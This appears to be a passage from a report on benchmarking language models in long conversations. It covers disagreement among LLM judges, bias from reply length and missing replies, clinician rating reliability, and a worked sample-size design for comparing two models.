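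GPT-5.5 has the highest average score and Grok 4.5 has the highest score when all three runs must succeed, but the differences between the two are not statistically significant. The seven leading configurations differ more in how consistently they succeed than in whether they can succeed at all. Their scores span 3.4 points when the best of three runs counts, 6.4 points when the runs are averaged, and 11.8 points when all three must succeed.

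### Who grades

Hy-MultiTurn uses three LLM judges from different companies to score every skill that software can't check. They gave the same verdict 94% of the time. Qwen 3.6 gave the highest scores, averaging 63.8, compared with 60.1 for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and 59.0 for GPT-5.2. But any two of the judges ranked the 22 configurations in almost the same order (ρ of at least 0.98).

Even with such a high correlation, rankings near the top can change depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks seventh when GPT-5.2 is the judge, with 67.7, and joint third when Qwen is, with 76.4. No other model's scores varied as much. Buyers with a shortlist should therefore look at each judge's scores as well as the average, and should only compare models using scores from the same judge.

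DistressBench went further and replaced the whole panel with three different judges. The new panel scored the 25 models 4.5 points lower on average, but the correlation between the two rankings was ρ = 0.996 and no model moved more than two places.

Judges that agree may all be making the same mistake. *RankJudge*, by Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), tests the judges themselves. In each pair of conversations, one has a flaw planted in a single turn, such as the assistant contradicting something it said earlier. The judge has to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the kind of flaw. The 21 judges varied widely, with Elo ratings from 762 to 1,959. Stronger models were not always better judges, as Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

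The model that writes a test can also have an advantage in judging it. GPT-5.5 generated the conversations and ranked second as a judge. When the researchers had Opus 4.7 generate them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third, while the other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order. The experiment tested judges rather than the models they grade, but it is a reason to be cautious about MTVA-Bench, the test of voice agents, because the winning model had generated its scenarios.

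People's judgments and automatic checks can also differ on whether a task succeeded. When people played the customer in τ-bench, they judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong. The automatic check accepts only one final state of the database, and a customer may be happy with a refund that the company's policy forbids. An agent that customers like may not be the one that follows policy, so it makes sense to grade the task and the conversation separately here too, as MTVA-Bench does.

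### Longer replies, missing replies and unmatched conversations

DistressBench's ranking barely changed when new judges scored the replies, but it is much more sensitive to reply length. Its score is the weighted share of the clinicians' criteria that a reply meets, and a longer reply has more chances to meet them. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote replies with a median length of 747 words, while the median across models was 320. A simple correction for length moved it from first place to seventh. The correction may be too harsh, since naming a crisis line or setting out a safety plan takes words. But someone in distress may not read a 747-word reply, and the criteria don't account for that.

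The way a benchmark scores missing replies can also change which model ranks higher. Claude Fable 5 sometimes returned nothing, apparently because of a filter, and Rein and colleagues scored each missing reply as zero. Under this rule, Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by 0.716 to 0.694. On the 668 conversations that both models answered, Fable 5 was ahead by 0.749 to 0.726. A zero is appropriate because no reply fails a user in crisis, but a reader of the main table would wrongly conclude that the newer model writes better replies.

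The benchmark also shows how hard it is to attribute a difference in scores to the number of turns. Across all models, the average score was 0.742 on the 299 single-turn conversations and 0.685 on the 419 multi-turn ones. But the two groups contain different conversations with different criteria. The multi-turn conversations may describe harder situations, or the clinicians may have demanded more of the models in them. The models also had to continue from their own earlier replies. Rein and colleagues report the gap but decline to explain it, which is right because the conversations are unmatched.

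The researchers tried to find where in a conversation replies got worse. Three clinicians rated 492 individual replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and as fit or unfit to send. The researchers measured agreement with κ, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Because κ was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send, they withdrew the ratings. The same clinicians reached 0.64 when they judged last replies against specific criteria, such as whether the reply named a crisis service.

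κ can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly every item gets the same rating. On whether replies contained a disclaimer, for instance, the clinicians agreed 93% of the time and κ was only 0.27. That may account for part of the failure here. In any case, a claim that a model gets worse from the tenth turn on needs a rule that says exactly what counts as worse, and evidence that two people can apply it to the same reply with the same result.

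### A test for two models with equal overall scores

Suppose a company is choosing between models A and B, which have equal overall scores, and wants to know whether they differ by ten points in long conversations. It writes 120 tasks based on its own work, 30 for each of four abilities: continuing to follow an early instruction, using a detail mentioned in passing, dropping information the user takes back, and standing by a correct answer.

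Each task comes in versions of 1, 5, 20 and 50 turns. The one-turn version contains all the information, including any corrections and objections, and is the control that DistressBench lacks. The longer versions spread the same information over the conversation and add unrelated exchanges. The company fixes the right answer and the grading rule before it adds these exchanges, and discards any exchange that would change the answer, as Ye and colleagues did. Both models talk to the same simulated user, which comes from a third developer and reveals details only when they come up. Each model continues from its own earlier replies.

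The number of tasks depends on two kinds of noise. The true gap between A and B varies from task to task, with variance ω². Each run also adds chance variation, with variance v. If each model runs each task K times, the observed gap on one task has variance ω² + 2v/K. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs

n = 7.85 × (ω² + 2v/K) / δ²

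tasks, where 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², from the bell curve. For two models that succeed about 60% of the time, ω² = 0.05 and v = 0.10 are plausible, though a small pilot should replace these guesses. A ten-point gap means δ = 0.10.

| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Conversations per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | 197 |
| 2 | 118 | 236 |
| 4 | 79 | 316 |
| 8 | 59 | 472 |

If A and B got different tasks, the company would need about 373 tasks for each model, so giving both the same tasks saves nearly half the work. Estimating only the average takes the fewest runs when the company uses many tasks and runs each once. It runs each task four times because it also wants to measure pass^4.

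With four runs, 79 tasks are enough to detect a ten-point gap at one length. To find out whether the conversation produced the gap, the company also has to compare the gap at 20 turns with the gap at one turn, which takes four sets of runs instead of two. If the change in the gap varies between tasks as much as the gap itself, the variance is ω² + 4v/K and the company needs 118 tasks, so it writes 120. It runs 3,840 conversations with a total of 72,960 turns. It chooses 20 turns as the main comparison in advance because relying on any of three comparisons would make a false alarm more likely.

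Suppose A and B tie on the one-turn version and score 65% and 55% at 20 turns. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about 4 to 16 points, so the difference is real, though it may be small. Each of the four demands has only 30 tasks, so its interval is about twice as wide, and the company can reliably detect only gaps of 16 points or more. If one demand matters most, such as standing by a correct answer, the company should write 79 tasks for that demand alone.

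The company reports the average and pass^4 for every length and every demand. Software grades whatever it can, and two judges grade the rest. Neither judge comes from the developers of A, B or the simulated user. The company lists each judge's scores separately, along with the median reply length and the number of empty replies.

Finally, people should repeat part of the test in place of simulated users, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. In SimulatorArena, conversations of about seven turns took people more than 20 minutes, so 40 tasks of 20 turns with each model would take roughly 80 hours. With one run per task, 40 tasks are enough to detect a gap of about 22 points but would probably miss a ten-point gap. The conversations would also show whether the company's real users write the short, incomplete messages that simulated users seldom send.
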